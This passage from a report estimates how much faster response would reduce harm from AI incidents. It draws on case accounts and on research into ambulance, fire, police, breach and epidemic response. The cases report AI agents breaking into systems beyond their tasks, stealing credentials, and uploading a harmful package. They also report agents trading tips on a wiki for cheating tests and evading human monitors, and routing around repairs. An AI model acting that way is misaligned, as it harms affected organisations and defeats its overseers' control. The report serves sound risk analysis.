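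OpenAI's slowness hurt OpenAI more than Hugging Face, since the intrusion at Hugging Face had been over for a week when the two companies shared their findings. Between July 13 and July 19, the agents turned to OpenAI's own research systems and gained administrator access to a group of servers. They read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, according to Axios. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, the day after Hugging Face's public notice, but only as a customer asking whether its data were safe. If someone had checked then whether OpenAI's own tests were the source, the company might have stopped the agents two days before they reached those servers.

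### Three months in Anthropic's records

Anthropic took longer to notice its incidents but much less time to find them once it looked. The three break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity exercises began in April, and Anthropic started searching its test records on Thursday, July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, had identified all three incidents by Friday, and notified the affected organisations on Monday, July 27. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

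For the earliest cases, the detection delay was therefore between 12 and 16 weeks, although the search took about a day. The evidence had been in Anthropic's files throughout. Anthropic later said it had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. A weekly search of every record could have cut the delay to about a week, if it worked as well as the one in July. A weekly search would need no night staff.

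An earlier search would have prevented less harm than the long delay suggests. In the most serious case, Claude took credentials in four separate runs and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. A review a week later could not have undone any copying. But the company could have changed its stolen credentials three months sooner, and Anthropic could perhaps have cancelled some of the later runs. How many depends on how far apart the runs were, and Anthropic's account doesn't date them individually.

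In a different case, the harmful package that Claude uploaded to PyPI was online for roughly an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. That rate, about one system every four minutes, is a rare direct observation of how quickly an AI incident caused harm. If the installations were independent, chance alone makes 15 in an hour compatible with an underlying rate of anywhere from 8 to 25 per hour.

The figure doesn't help much in estimating what would have happened over a longer period. If PyPI had not removed the package and systems had kept installing it at the same rate, it would have reached 180 systems by hour 12 and 1,080 by hour 72, so the duty team would have saved 900 systems. But some security companies run scanners that automatically install new packages to check them, and at least one of the 15 systems was such a scanner. If most of the others were too, the installs would have come in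 a burst and then stopped. With a ceiling of 20 systems, three quarters of the harm would have happened in the first hour and nearly all of it by hour 12, so the duty team would have saved no systems.

The same observation is therefore consistent with a saving of 900 systems or no saving at all. The times of the 15 installations would help distinguish these cases, because a steady rate would spread them across the hour, while a burst would put most of them near the start. A developer investigating such an incident should record the time of each installation as well as the total.

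The harm also varied widely between systems. On the security company's scanner, Claude's code stole credentials that Claude then used to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic describes nothing comparable for the other 14 systems. A simple count weights all 15 systems equally, although one may account for most of the damage.

PyPI's security software removed the package long before anyone at Anthropic knew about it. The package stopped reaching new systems one hour after the upload, so a team that needs 12 hours to respond would have saved no time. If Anthropic instead counted from the upload to its own discovery, it would find a delay of weeks or months and expect a large benefit from shortening it. Hugging Face likewise cut off OpenAI's agents a week before OpenAI realised they were there. The slow response in the basic equation should therefore end when anyone stops the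 harm, including the victim or a third party.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Most accounts date the breach to June 18. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to Australia's parliament, places it between 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in Canberra, when it was still June 18 in the United States.

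OpenAI noticed the access only when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs after the Hugging Face incident. It has said it found the activity in mid-August, and the parliamentary documents show that its security team had written it up by August 12. The company notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10, 84 days after the access. About 55 of those days passed before OpenAI knew, and 29 after.

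The 29-day delay was largely OpenAI's choice. The company wanted to finish its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), and it now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its handling of the incident. A short early warning might have contained some errors, but the agency could have started its own checks knowing little more than which website to look at.

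Further delays followed inside the government. OpenAI had sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day:

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Time since the email |
|---|---|---|
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | The email arrives | – |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Staff see it | 35.5 hours |
| September 14 | Staff begin checking the weakness after a weekend | 4 days |
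| September 15 | Staff confirm it and tell the national cyber agency | 5 days |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of it | 9 days |
| September 22 | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 12 days |

Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable. But none of the delays in the table made the original intrusion any worse. On the first day, the agent had already read program files and settings, listed other files, taken some non-public data and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had accessed patients' records or kept a way back in. A response that began after the first morning had no value in reducing the harm from the intrusion, whether it came in June or in September.

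Earlier notice could still have reduced a different risk, that somebody else would find the weakness and use it for something worse before the agency dealt with it in mid-September. Suppose the chance of this was 1 in 1,000 each day (an invented figure). If OpenAI had detected the intrusion immediately and told the agency the same day, the chance of a second intrusion would have fallen by about 8 percentage points. Sending the notice on August 12 would have lowered it by about 3 points, and reading the email as soon as it arrived by about 0.15. The delay in reading the email was probably the easiest to fix, since OpenAI needed only to telephone someone. The nine days before the prime minister's office heard about the intrusion added almost nothing to this risk, because the technical staff were already at work.

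These savings are worth much only if a second intrusion would have been serious. If an intrusion would have cost $10 million, reducing its probability by 3 percentage points is worth $300,000. The reduction would be worth far less if the weakness could have exposed only statistics and program files. The agent's behaviour is poor evidence of what could have been exposed, because an attacker looking for patients' records would have tried different things.

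### Harm that builds up over weeks

In all of these cases, most of the direct harm happened quickly, but an incident on a German wiki lasted much longer. OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant site about programming, to exchange tips on cheating in tests and avoiding human monitors. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that this went on for roughly two months and produced more than 15,000 edits (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

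That is about 250 edits a day. If the pace was steady, stopping the agents after a week would have prevented almost 90% of the edits, and cutting the response time from 72 hours to 12 would have prevented about 600. The site's moderators began deleting pages in June, but one agent told the others where to find a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, so the researchers infer that the company had noticed and shut the agents down. OpenAI hasn't said when it found out.

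The number of edits measures harm to the moderators, who had to clean them up, better than it measures harm to anyone else. The vandalism itself was a small loss because the website was nearly abandoned. The tips might have done more harm by helping agents misbehave elsewhere, and a single good tip could matter more than thousands of edits. In that case, most of the harm could have happened early, even though the edits continued for weeks.

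A consumer product can do measurable harm much faster. The clearest example is Grok, which made about 6,700 sexual deepfakes an hour at its peak, according to Gomez and colleagues. At that rate, containing the problem 60 hours sooner would prevent about 400,000 images. This is an upper limit, because production was slower outside the peak, and the average can't be inferred from the peak alone. Images already made can also keep harming the people in them, so even immediate containment wouldn't stop all the harm. Still, an hour's delay here plainly affects many people, which can't be said of the Medicare portal.

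### What reporting deadlines would have changed

California's SB 53 sets a deadline of 15 days for reporting incidents, or 24 hours in an emergency, and New York's RAISE Act sets one of 72 hours. According to Nolan, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days and the most severe within two. None of these rules sets a deadline for containing an incident.

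The companies' delays look very different depending on when the clock starts:

| Incident | From start to discovery | From discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day |
| Anthropic's earliest case | 85 to 114 days | 3 days |
| Medicare portal | About 55 days | About 29 days |

Measured from discovery, OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face would have met all of these deadlines, and Anthropic's notices would have easily met the 15-day ones. Only the Medicare notice would have missed them all. A 15-day limit would have moved it up two weeks, to August 27, and a 72-hour limit would have moved it to August 15. Even a rule requiring notice immediately on discovery would have removed only 29 of the 84 days, because the other 55 passed before discovery.

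This comparison uses the deadlines as benchmarks, and they may not have applied to these incidents. They require reports to the authorities rather than to victims, so the Australian agency would have benefited only if a foreign regulator had passed the warning on. Nolan found no US law that would have forced OpenAI to disclose incidents like the one on the wiki. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that new US transparency laws wouldn't cover such incidents. In Europe, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but didn't say when.

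The definition of discovery leaves more room for delay than the number of days allowed. An internal team at OpenAI knew about the messages and the internet access in late May, and on-call staff knew more on June 27. The deadline would run from May if discovery means that any employee has seen the behaviour, but from July if it means that the company has understood the incident. The second definition gives more time to a company that investigates slowly, while the stricter first one would require employees to report many odd events that turn out to be harmless.

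Faster disclosure can still prevent harm at other organisations. OpenAI's public announcement led Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic found its incidents three days after the announcement. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in a review that followed the same event. If OpenAI had published a warning in early June, Anthropic might have searched about seven weeks sooner, perhaps before some of its incidents happened. A developer that counts only the harm from its own systems would leave this benefit out of the basic equation, but a regulator would want to include it. A confidential report to an authority would bring the same benefit only if the authority warned other companies.

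### How far case reports can be trusted

These few incidents aren't a fair sample, and the selection distorts the delays in both directions. An incident that somebody stops within minutes rarely becomes public, which makes the known delays too long. Incidents that nobody has found yet are also missing, and these have the longest delays. A search in July, for example, would miss an incident from June that goes unnoticed for a year. The average published delay would therefore be a poor estimate of the response time of the developer in the running example.

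Companies also wrote much of the evidence about themselves. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the Hugging Face incident on terms OpenAI set. Nolan reports that they had a few days in its offices and that their review covered roughly the week of the break-in, leaving out the separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the goodwill of the companies they investigate. The main dates of the break-in are more trustworthy than the rest of the evidence because Hugging Face reconstructed them from its own records. When the two companies compared findings, they found that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in OpenAI's evidence. There is no similar outside confirmation of when OpenAI's staff first understood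 the warnings in May and June.

Most of these incidents did little harm, and the agents involved at Hugging Face and at the three organisations that Anthropic's models attacked were running in tests with weaker safeguards than customers' products have. The timelines are good evidence that a company can fail to notice what its own agents are doing for months, but much weaker evidence about how quickly a disaster would unfold. Harm may grow very differently over time when an agent shuts down a hospital than when it copies test answers.

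We can only estimate the harm that a faster response would have avoided, because we can't rerun the incident. For the Hugging Face break-in, the estimate depends on whether an earlier alarm would have persuaded staff to stop the test, and whether their repairs would then have held. The June 27 alarm and the July 5 repairs are reasons to doubt both. If a developer assumes a 50% chance that staff would have stopped the test, and a 50% chance that the repairs would have held after a stop, the chance that earlier detection would have prevented the break-in is only 25%.

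## Studies of response time in medicine, fire, security and epidemics

Ambulance crews, firefighters and police answer thousands of similar calls a year, so researchers can estimate the value of speed by comparing fast responses with slow ones. The comparison is difficult because response speed usually depends on how severe the emergency is.

### Why slow ambulances can look safer

Suppose ambulances reach 100 people in cardiac arrest after 6 minutes, and 80 of them die. They reach another 100 people with broken wrists after 14 minutes, and none die. The group that waited longer had a much lower death rate, although waiting helped nobody. Crews hurry to the worst cases, so a simple comparison mixes the effect of speed with the effect of severity. This confounding by severity makes speed look less valuable than it is.

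Wilde (2013), in *Do Emergency Medical System Response Times Matter for Health Outcomes?*, argued that medical research had generally found no link between response time and deaths because ambulance crews drive faster to sicker patients. Adjusting for severity removes only part of this bias, because the driver may know things about the patient that are missing from the researcher's data.

Wilde solved this problem with an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the response time but has no other connection with the patient's chances. Using call records from Utah, Wilde chose the distance from the emergency to the nearest ambulance agency's headquarters. Crews can drive faster when a patient is dying, but this distance doesn't depend on how sick the patient is. If distant patients wait two minutes longer on average and their death rate is 0.4 percentage points higher (invented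 figures), each minute of waiting adds 0.2 points to the death rate. *Does Every Minute Really Count?*, a French study, uses time on the road for a similar reason.

With this method, Wilde found that response times significantly affected both deaths and the likelihood of hospital admission, but not the treatment patients received there. The result depends on patients far from an ambulance station being otherwise similar to those nearby. They may not be, since they may also live far from a hospital.

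Lucchese (2018), in *Emergency Medical Performance*, used rain to estimate the effect of ambulance delays. The data cover 30,149 ambulance missions to patients with heart and circulatory problems in the Italian region of Liguria. Each millimetre of rain in an hour slowed the ambulances by 0.34 minutes and raised the share of patients in the most severe condition on arrival by about 0.5 percentage points, which implies an effect of about 1.5 points per minute of delay. For deaths before admission to hospital, the effect was 0.7 points per minute, compared with 0.3 in a simple regression, where confounding hid more than half of the effect.

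Rain slows ambulances only slightly, by about 20 seconds per millimetre, which makes the estimate fragile. If rain also raised the death rate by 0.1 points per millimetre in some other way, for example by slowing the drive to hospital, the estimated effect of a one-minute delay would be about 0.3 points too high. Lucchese found that rain had little effect on the drive to hospital, because ambulances carrying patients go slowly anyway, but could not rule one out.

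The figure also can't apply to large changes in response time. Only 4% of these patients died before admission, so at 0.7 points per minute, arriving six minutes sooner would imply a death rate below zero. The estimate describes small changes around the average response of 28 minutes, and multiplying it by a large number of minutes would be a mistake, even for another ambulance service.

Comparing whole areas also avoids the problem of crews hurrying to the worst cases, since a county's typical response time doesn't depend on which of its patients are sickest. HealthDay (2019) reported on a study of 2.2 million ambulance responses to car crashes in 2,268 US counties. The death rate from crashes was 46% higher in counties where ambulances typically took 12 minutes or more than in those where they took less than 7. The researchers adjusted for how rural each county was, its access to trauma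 care and its traffic laws. But counties with slow ambulances may also have faster roads or older cars, which the adjustment might not capture.

Shen and Hsia found that when emergency department closures lengthened heart attack patients' drives by 30 minutes or more, 90-day mortality rose by 6.58 percentage points compared with patients whose drive stayed the same. They attribute most of the increase to the delay rather than to a lack of specialised cardiac treatment. The increase works out to at most 0.22 points per minute of added driving, about a third of Lucchese's figure. The two studies cover different patients and count deaths over different periods, so they don't contradict each other, but they show how much the value of a minute varies even for heart patients.

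Studies of emergency department closures also vary in their results. The review *Emergency Department Closures and Patient Outcomes* reports that earlier work by Shen and Hsia linked travel time increases of less than 10 minutes to modest rises in mortality that faded after three years, and that some other studies found no consistent effect. A closure may also send more patients to the remaining hospitals, so crowding could account for some of the extra deaths.

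### When more than the speed changes

A measure that speeds up a response often changes something else too. In December 2022, England's health service began spending £700 million to move patients out of hospital sooner, mostly into care homes or care in their own homes. Ambulances had been queuing outside hospitals that had no beds for their patients. Yuan and Clarke (2025), in *From Bottlenecks to Bedside*, compared results just before and just after the improvement began in January 2023. The time lost in these queues halved, and ambulances reached the most urgent cases 2.5 minutes sooner. Thirty-day survival after cardiac arrest rose by 3.6%, from a base of 9%.

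The money saved ambulance time without buying ambulances, because hospital beds were the bottleneck. Easing that bottleneck also meant that patients arrived at less crowded hospitals, so we can't attribute all the extra survivors to the 2.5 minutes saved. Ambulance strikes also overlapped with the period, making it harder to separate the effect of the money from other changes that winter.

English emergency departments were given a target to treat patients within four hours. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) estimates that the target cut the affected waits by 21 minutes and mortality by 14%. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them. Gruber and colleagues conclude from the patterns of severity and crowding that the shorter waits saved the lives. This is plausible, but it requires separating the effect of shorter waits from the effect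 of the changes in care, which the same policy caused.

In Stockholm, private ambulances reached patients 7% sooner than public ones, but their patients were 1.4% more likely to die within three years. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022) estimate that this difference amounts to about 420 additional deaths a year. Their paper, *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, compared patients who called from the same residential block, an area of about 190 by 140 metres. The county pays both kinds of provider, and dispatchers choose an ambulance without regard to who owns it.

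Private crews left 32% more patients at home and recognised fewer cases of heart disease. Knutsson and Tyrefors think the firms saved money on staff by using longer hours, more temporary workers and less training. The county monitored response times closely but didn't tie any fines to patients' health. A developer could repeat this mistake by hiring a duty team that answers every alert within minutes but can't tell a harmless test from a break-in. If the faster team were worse at judging alerts, L(T) − L(T−Δ) would overstate the harm it avoids, because the harm curve applies only if both teams do equally good work once they arrive.

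### Fires

*Tidsfaktorns betydelse vid räddningsinsatser 2025*, a fact sheet from the Swedish civil defence agency (MCF), gives the monetary value of five minutes of response time for each type of call-out. It draws on studies by Jaldell from 2004, 2017 and 2025, and combines property damage with the value of deaths and injuries, including the costs of care and lost work.

| Call-out | Value of five minutes (Swedish kronor) | Share of call-outs | Share of total value |
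|---|---|---|---|
| Drowning or near-drowning | 1,139,300 | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Fire or near-fire in a building | 420,900 | 8.8% | 37.1% |
| First aid before an ambulance arrives | 218,300 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| Traffic accident | 146,400 | 14.1% | 20.6% |
| Automatic alarm with no fire | 0 | 32.3% | 0% |

If the value is spread evenly across the minutes saved, each minute is worth about 84,000 kronor (roughly $8,600) per building fire. A minute is worth nearly three times as much in a drowning, but drownings are so rare that they contribute far less to the total.

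These values are less precise than they look. Several come from the 2004 study, and MCF has adjusted them for price changes without updating the mix of events within each category. They also depend on choices about the value of a life, so another country could calculate different values for the same fires.

Responding five minutes faster is worth an average of 100,000 kronor per call-out. Leaving out automatic alarms and other events with no risk of harm raises the average to 163,000. The higher average applies only to the remaining call-outs, so a fire service that multiplied it by its total number of call-outs would overstate the value of speed by 63%.

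VU Amsterdam's *Research confirms* (2025) describes a Dutch analysis of 15,576 fires between 2018 and 2022. The likelihood of severe damage or total loss rose almost linearly, by about 1.2% with each minute of delay. The likelihood of total loss alone rose about twice as fast after the tenth minute. If that pattern holds, cutting response time from 15 minutes to 10 would prevent about twice as many total losses as cutting it from 10 to 5.

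Caroline Jagtenberg, one of the researchers, says the team has proved the connection conclusively, but it is less certain how much of it is due to the drive itself. Fire engines take longest to reach remote buildings, where people may also notice fires later, so a fire could already be larger when somebody calls. Part of the damage would then be due to late detection. Jagtenberg and colleagues suggest smaller vehicles that could leave sooner with fewer than the usual six firefighters, but it isn't yet clear how effective these would be.

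### Police calls and computer break-ins

Police dispatchers, like ambulance dispatchers, give priority to the worst calls, which biases simple comparisons of fast and slow responses. DeAngelo, Toger and Weisburd (2021), in *Police Response Time and Injury Outcomes*, used an instrumental variable to correct for this in data on emergency calls in Dallas, and found that a slower response makes an injury more likely. The simple comparison did not show this, according to the abstract of *Police Response Times and Injury Outcomes*. The effect was strongest for women, according to Uppsala University's *Research on emergency calls published in the prestigious The Economic Journal* (2023), and the researchers suggest that faster responses could reduce injuries from domestic violence. That would make sense if the danger in domestic violence often continues until officers arrive, unlike in burglaries,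 where the burglar has usually left by then.

Computer break-ins are a closer match for AI incidents, but the best-known figures come from companies that sell security services. In each of IBM's annual data breach reports from 2021 to 2025, breaches that took more than 200 days to identify and contain cost over $1 million more on average than shorter ones. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reports the median time intruders spend in a network before anyone detects them. This "dwell time" fell from more than a year in 2011 to 11 days in 2024.

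IBM's 2025 edition gives an average of 241 days from the start of a breach to its containment, about 22 times Mandiant's figure. Mandiant measures only the time to detection and reports a median, which a few very long intrusions barely affect. The two companies also study different victims. A developer could make the same duty team look urgently needed or unnecessary, depending on which figure it used as the slow response time.

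The decline in median dwell time that Mandiant reports is also weak evidence that defenders have improved. Ransomware attackers end the dwell time themselves when they demand payment, and by then they have already done much of the damage. If ransomware attacks become more common, the median falls even when nobody gets better at detection.

IBM's comparison is also confounded, probably in the opposite direction from the ambulance studies. Long breaches may cost more because the intruders were more skilled, the network was larger or the victim was badly organised. Suppose careless intruders cause $3 million of damage and defenders find them after 50 days, while skilled intruders cause $5 million and stay hidden for 300 days, and both do all their damage in the first week. Dividing the extra $2 million by the extra 250 days gives $8,000 a day, but finding the skilled intruders in 50 days would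 save nothing.

Ambulances reach the worst cases fastest, so simply comparing outcomes after fast and slow responses understates the value of speed. The same comparison probably overstates it for break-ins, where the worst cases may be the hardest to find. For AI incidents, the comparison could err in either direction, because staff would rush to an agent that had shut down a hospital but might take months to notice one that was stealing passwords and hiding the evidence.

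### Epidemics

The largest estimates of the value of faster response come from simulations of epidemics. Researchers can observe thousands of ambulance calls, but the United States had only one COVID-19 outbreak in the spring of 2020, so they have to model what would have happened if governments had acted sooner.

Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, fitted a model of transmission within and between counties to reported cases and deaths, then reran it with the same restrictions starting earlier. In the version they released in May 2020, starting one week earlier led to about 36,000 fewer deaths by May 3, out of about 65,000, and starting two weeks earlier led to about 54,000 fewer.

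Responding one week earlier cut deaths from 65,000 to 29,000, and responding two weeks earlier cut them to 11,000. The first week gained prevented twice as many deaths as the second, but each more than halved the deaths that remained. This matches an exponential harm curve where deaths double about every five and a half days.

The simulation assumes that people would have obeyed restrictions just as well a week earlier, when far fewer people had died and the public had less reason to be afraid. It also stops on May 3. Some people who survived to that date in the simulation could have caught the virus later, so part of the avoided harm may only have been postponed. The basic equation should include only harm that is prevented permanently, which can be much smaller than the gap on a given day between the curves with and without earlier restrictions.

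Postponing harm is still valuable if a better response becomes available in the meantime. *Impact of the 100 Days Mission for Vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley et al., 2024), a modelling study in *The Lancet Global Health*, estimates that having vaccines within 100 days would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths. The estimate assumes the early vaccine, so it doesn't measure how likely one is or how much of the gain a given investment would produce. Similarly, a developer who simulates containing an incident within 12 hours learns how much that speed would help, but still has to find out whether the duty team can achieve it.

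### What carries over to AI incidents

Some of these results may apply to AI incidents that cause harm by the same mechanism. A virus spreads between people much as a worm spreads between computers. A violent person can keep injuring a victim until the police arrive, just as a chatbot can keep giving dangerous advice until somebody switches it off. A late response can't restore a burnt house, a damaged heart or a deleted database.

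| Shared mechanism | Evidence from other fields | Possible AI incident | What the developer must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | COVID-19 (simulated) | An agent copies itself to other machines | Doubling time, and the number of machines it could reach |
| Continuing exposure | Police calls (measured) | A chatbot gives dangerous advice | People harmed per hour |
| Irreversible injury | Heart patients and fires (measured) | An agent deletes data with no backup | When the deletion is likely to happen |

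The mechanism suggests which harm curve to try first, and the last column lists what would determine the curve's size. The developer can't apply the rates measured in these other fields to AI incidents. At Lucchese's 0.7 percentage points per minute, the 60 hours that the duty team saves would lower the death rate by 2,520 points, which is impossible. Dividing the cost of a long data breach by its length and applying the result to AI agents is the same kind of error, but it is harder to notice because the answer looks reasonable.

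The rate of incidents doesn't carry over either. The number of fires in Sweden depends on Swedish buildings, heating and cooking, so it can't be used to estimate how often an AI agent will escape its restrictions. Even a perfect estimate from another field of the harm avoided by faster response would leave λ, the rate of AI incidents, unknown.

Another difference is the point from which response time is measured. Lucchese measured it from the emergency call, and Wilde's data covered only the drive, so neither includes the time before anyone called for help. In the AI cases of 2026, the companies responsible spent most of the delay unaware that anything was wrong, and neither study measures the value of shortening that stage.

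Unlike a fire, a misbehaving agent can also get around the response, as OpenAI's agents did after the July 5 repairs. The harm curve may then rise again after containment, and studies of fires and heart attacks don't show how often to expect this.

The methods of these studies transfer to AI incidents better than their results do. Suppose a developer has 400 minor incidents a year in which agents copy records they shouldn't. Incidents that begin at night take 10 hours longer to contain, because fewer staff are working, and the agents copy 500 more records on average. If the night incidents are otherwise similar, each hour of delay leads to an average of 50 more copied records. Time of day then provides the variation in response time that distance provides in Wilde's study and rain in Lucchese's.

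The comparison would fail if the developer ran its largest jobs at night, since agents would then have more records within reach. Handling low-priority alerts in random order would avoid this problem, because chance would decide which incidents waited. But the developer could do this only where waiting is acceptable. It would learn the value of responding an hour sooner to minor incidents, and would still have to judge whether serious ones grow in the same way.

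## Scenario models and response exercises

If an incident has never happened, the developer has no data for comparing fast and slow responses to it. To estimate the duty team's value in such an incident, the developer has to imagine it step by step and calculate the harm under each response. This scenario model produces no new evidence, but it shows which assumptions most affect the estimate. Exercises can then test some of those assumptions, especially those about how quickly staff would act.

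### From a scenario to a number

A scenario starts with an initiating event, such as an agent obtaining a password it shouldn't have. An event tree branches wherever the incident could develop in different ways, and each branch has a probability. In the earlier example of replayed near misses, 40 stolen passwords a year led to an estimated 0.12 serious incidents a year. Suppose an agent that gets past the defences copies customer records in 60% of cases, deletes data in 30% and spreads to other machines in 10%. If it spreads, the developer thinks the harm is equally likely to double every 8 hours or every 24.

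Each branch then gets its own harm curve. With the curves from the earlier examples, the duty team's savings are:

| Branch | Share of incidents | Saving per incident | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies records ($10 million ceiling, 6-hour time constant) | 60% | $1.35 million | $0.81 million |
| Deletes $10 million of data (hazard of 0.01 an hour) | 30% | $4.0 million | $1.20 million |
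| Spreads, doubling every 8 hours | 5% | $51 million | $2.55 million |
| Spreads, doubling every 24 hours | 5% | $0.66 million | $0.03 million |

The average saving is $4.6 million per incident, or about $0.55 million a year, which is a ninth of the team's annual cost. The earlier estimate for incidents that begin with a stolen password was higher, at $6.1 million a year, because it assumed that harm always doubled every 8 hours. In the tree, harm grows that fast in only one incident in 20, but those incidents account for more than half of the saving.

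With fixed numbers, the developer can do this by hand. When the numbers are uncertain, a Monte Carlo simulation is easier. A computer runs the scenario thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs. For each simulated year, it draws a number of incidents, and for each incident a branch and a growth rate. It then calculates the harm twice, once with a response time drawn for the current process and once with one drawn for the duty team. Everything else stays the same, so any difference in harm comes from the response time. If the developer simulated two separate sets of years instead, it would need about 1.8 times as many for the same precision in this example.

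About 89% of the simulated years contain no incident, so the simulation must cover many years. Ten thousand years would give the average annual saving to within about $80,000, and a million years to within about $8,000. Those margins cover only the randomness of the simulation. If fast spreading happens in 1% of incidents rather than the assumed 5%, the true saving is about $310,000 a year, and simulating more years would not correct the error.

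### SaferAI's six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a detailed method of this kind, which they developed at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They tested it mainly on cyberattacks by people who use AI. It has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gave 560 possibilities, which they cut down to a representative few.
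2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that each step of the attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do. In practice these are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
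5. Ask specialists how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation, to get a range for the yearly damage.

If p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities of the steps and D is the damage, the expected yearly damage is

attackers × attempts × p₁ × p₂ × … × D

Suppose 50 groups each make four attempts a year, and the attack has three steps with success probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. At $5 million per successful attack, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If a new AI model raises the three probabilities to 60%, 50% and 20%, the expected damage triples to $60 million a year.

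Splitting an attack into steps shows which step is the bottleneck, and so where a defence would help most. But splitting it very finely can make the estimates worse, because specialists may each imagine a different version of the attack. It also takes a lot of specialists' time. Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time work from rare specialists for a single scenario.

As a check, one expert reviewer received twelve probabilities, three of them secretly falsified, and objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can catch large errors. It is weaker evidence that the other nine were right, since a reviewer could easily accept a plausible but wrong number.

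Response time isn't one of the four factors. It affects the damage and some of the probabilities, but the specialists estimate these for a typical defender, so the method can't yet show the duty team's value. The simplest change would be to replace the single damage figure D with a harm curve, L(T).

Response time also affects whether an attack succeeds, because many attacks take hours to complete. Suppose half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed finish their last step within 5 hours, and the other half need at least 20. A 72-hour response stops neither kind. The duty team, at 12 hours, stops all of the slower attacks, which halves the expected damage from $20 million to $10 million before counting any reduction in harm from the faster ones. A model with only a harm curve would leave out this effect unless the curve stayed at zero until the last step. The number of attempts could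 also change if attackers learn to avoid companies that respond quickly.

The same structure works for accidents. The number of agent runs replaces the number of attackers and attempts, and the steps become the failures that have to happen before anyone is harmed.

### Shared causes and Bayesian networks

Multiplying the average success probabilities of an attack's steps can give a badly wrong answer when those probabilities depend on a common cause. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds half the time, multiplying gives a 3% chance of success. But suppose the 50% averages two equally likely cases, one in which the attacker's AI model is capable and completes each step 90% of the time, and one in which it is weak and completes each step 10% of the time. The capable model then succeeds in 59% of attacks and the weak one almost never, for an average of about 30%.

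A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of its causes' values. In this example, arrows would run from the AI model's capability to all five steps. If the developer saw an agent complete the first step easily, the estimates for the other four would rise.

The duty team's value depends heavily on one such link. An agent that is good at spreading may also be good at hiding, so the fastest incidents could get the slowest responses. They could also get the quickest ones, because fast spreading is conspicuous. Suppose harm doubles every 8 or 24 hours with equal probability, and without the team containment takes 48 or 96 hours with equal probability. The team's average saving depends on how these go together:

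| Link between spreading and response | Average saving per incident |
|---|---|
| Fast-spreading incidents always take 96 hours | $205 million |
| No link | $104 million |
| Fast-spreading incidents always take 48 hours | $3.8 million |

In every row, the average doubling time is 16 hours and the average response time is 72 hours. A simulation that draws the two times independently would give $104 million, but its output would not show that the answer could be 27 times lower.

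Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, compare SaferAI's scenario-based method with a proposal built around Bayesian networks. The scenario method follows individual attacks and estimates their yearly damage. The network proposal models the wider system, including its defences, and estimates whether the risk has passed a threshold at which a company or regulator should act. The difference is partly one of emphasis, because Murray and colleagues also combine their estimates in a Bayesian network, which contains parts of event trees. They keep each specialist's estimates together in the simulation, so a pessimist's high numbers aren't mixed with an optimist's low ones. But they leave out some links, including the likely one between an attack's chance of success and the number of people who try it.

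Networks become hard to fill in as they grow. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations of those causes. A standard network also can't contain loops, but a real response has many. For example, staff block an agent, the agent finds another way in, and staff respond again. Jackson and colleagues suggest copying each variable for each time period, or adding a rule for how defenders react. Either change would let a developer include response time directly, but would require many more estimates.

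Workshop participants doubted that extra detail is worthwhile when the data are poor, and favoured building several simple models and comparing them. Two models might produce different estimates of the yearly damage but the same ranking of measures by how much damage they prevent, which is enough to choose between measures that cost the same. This agreement is less reassuring if both models use the same specialists' estimates, because any errors in those estimates would affect both.

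### Averaging too early

Using the average growth rate or doubling time can produce a large error even when every estimate is correct. In the earlier example, where harm was equally likely to double every 8 hours or every 24, the duty team's expected saving was about $26 million. Calculating the saving from the average doubling time of 16 hours gives only $2.1 million. Averaging the growth rates instead gives a doubling time of 12 hours and a saving of $6.2 million.

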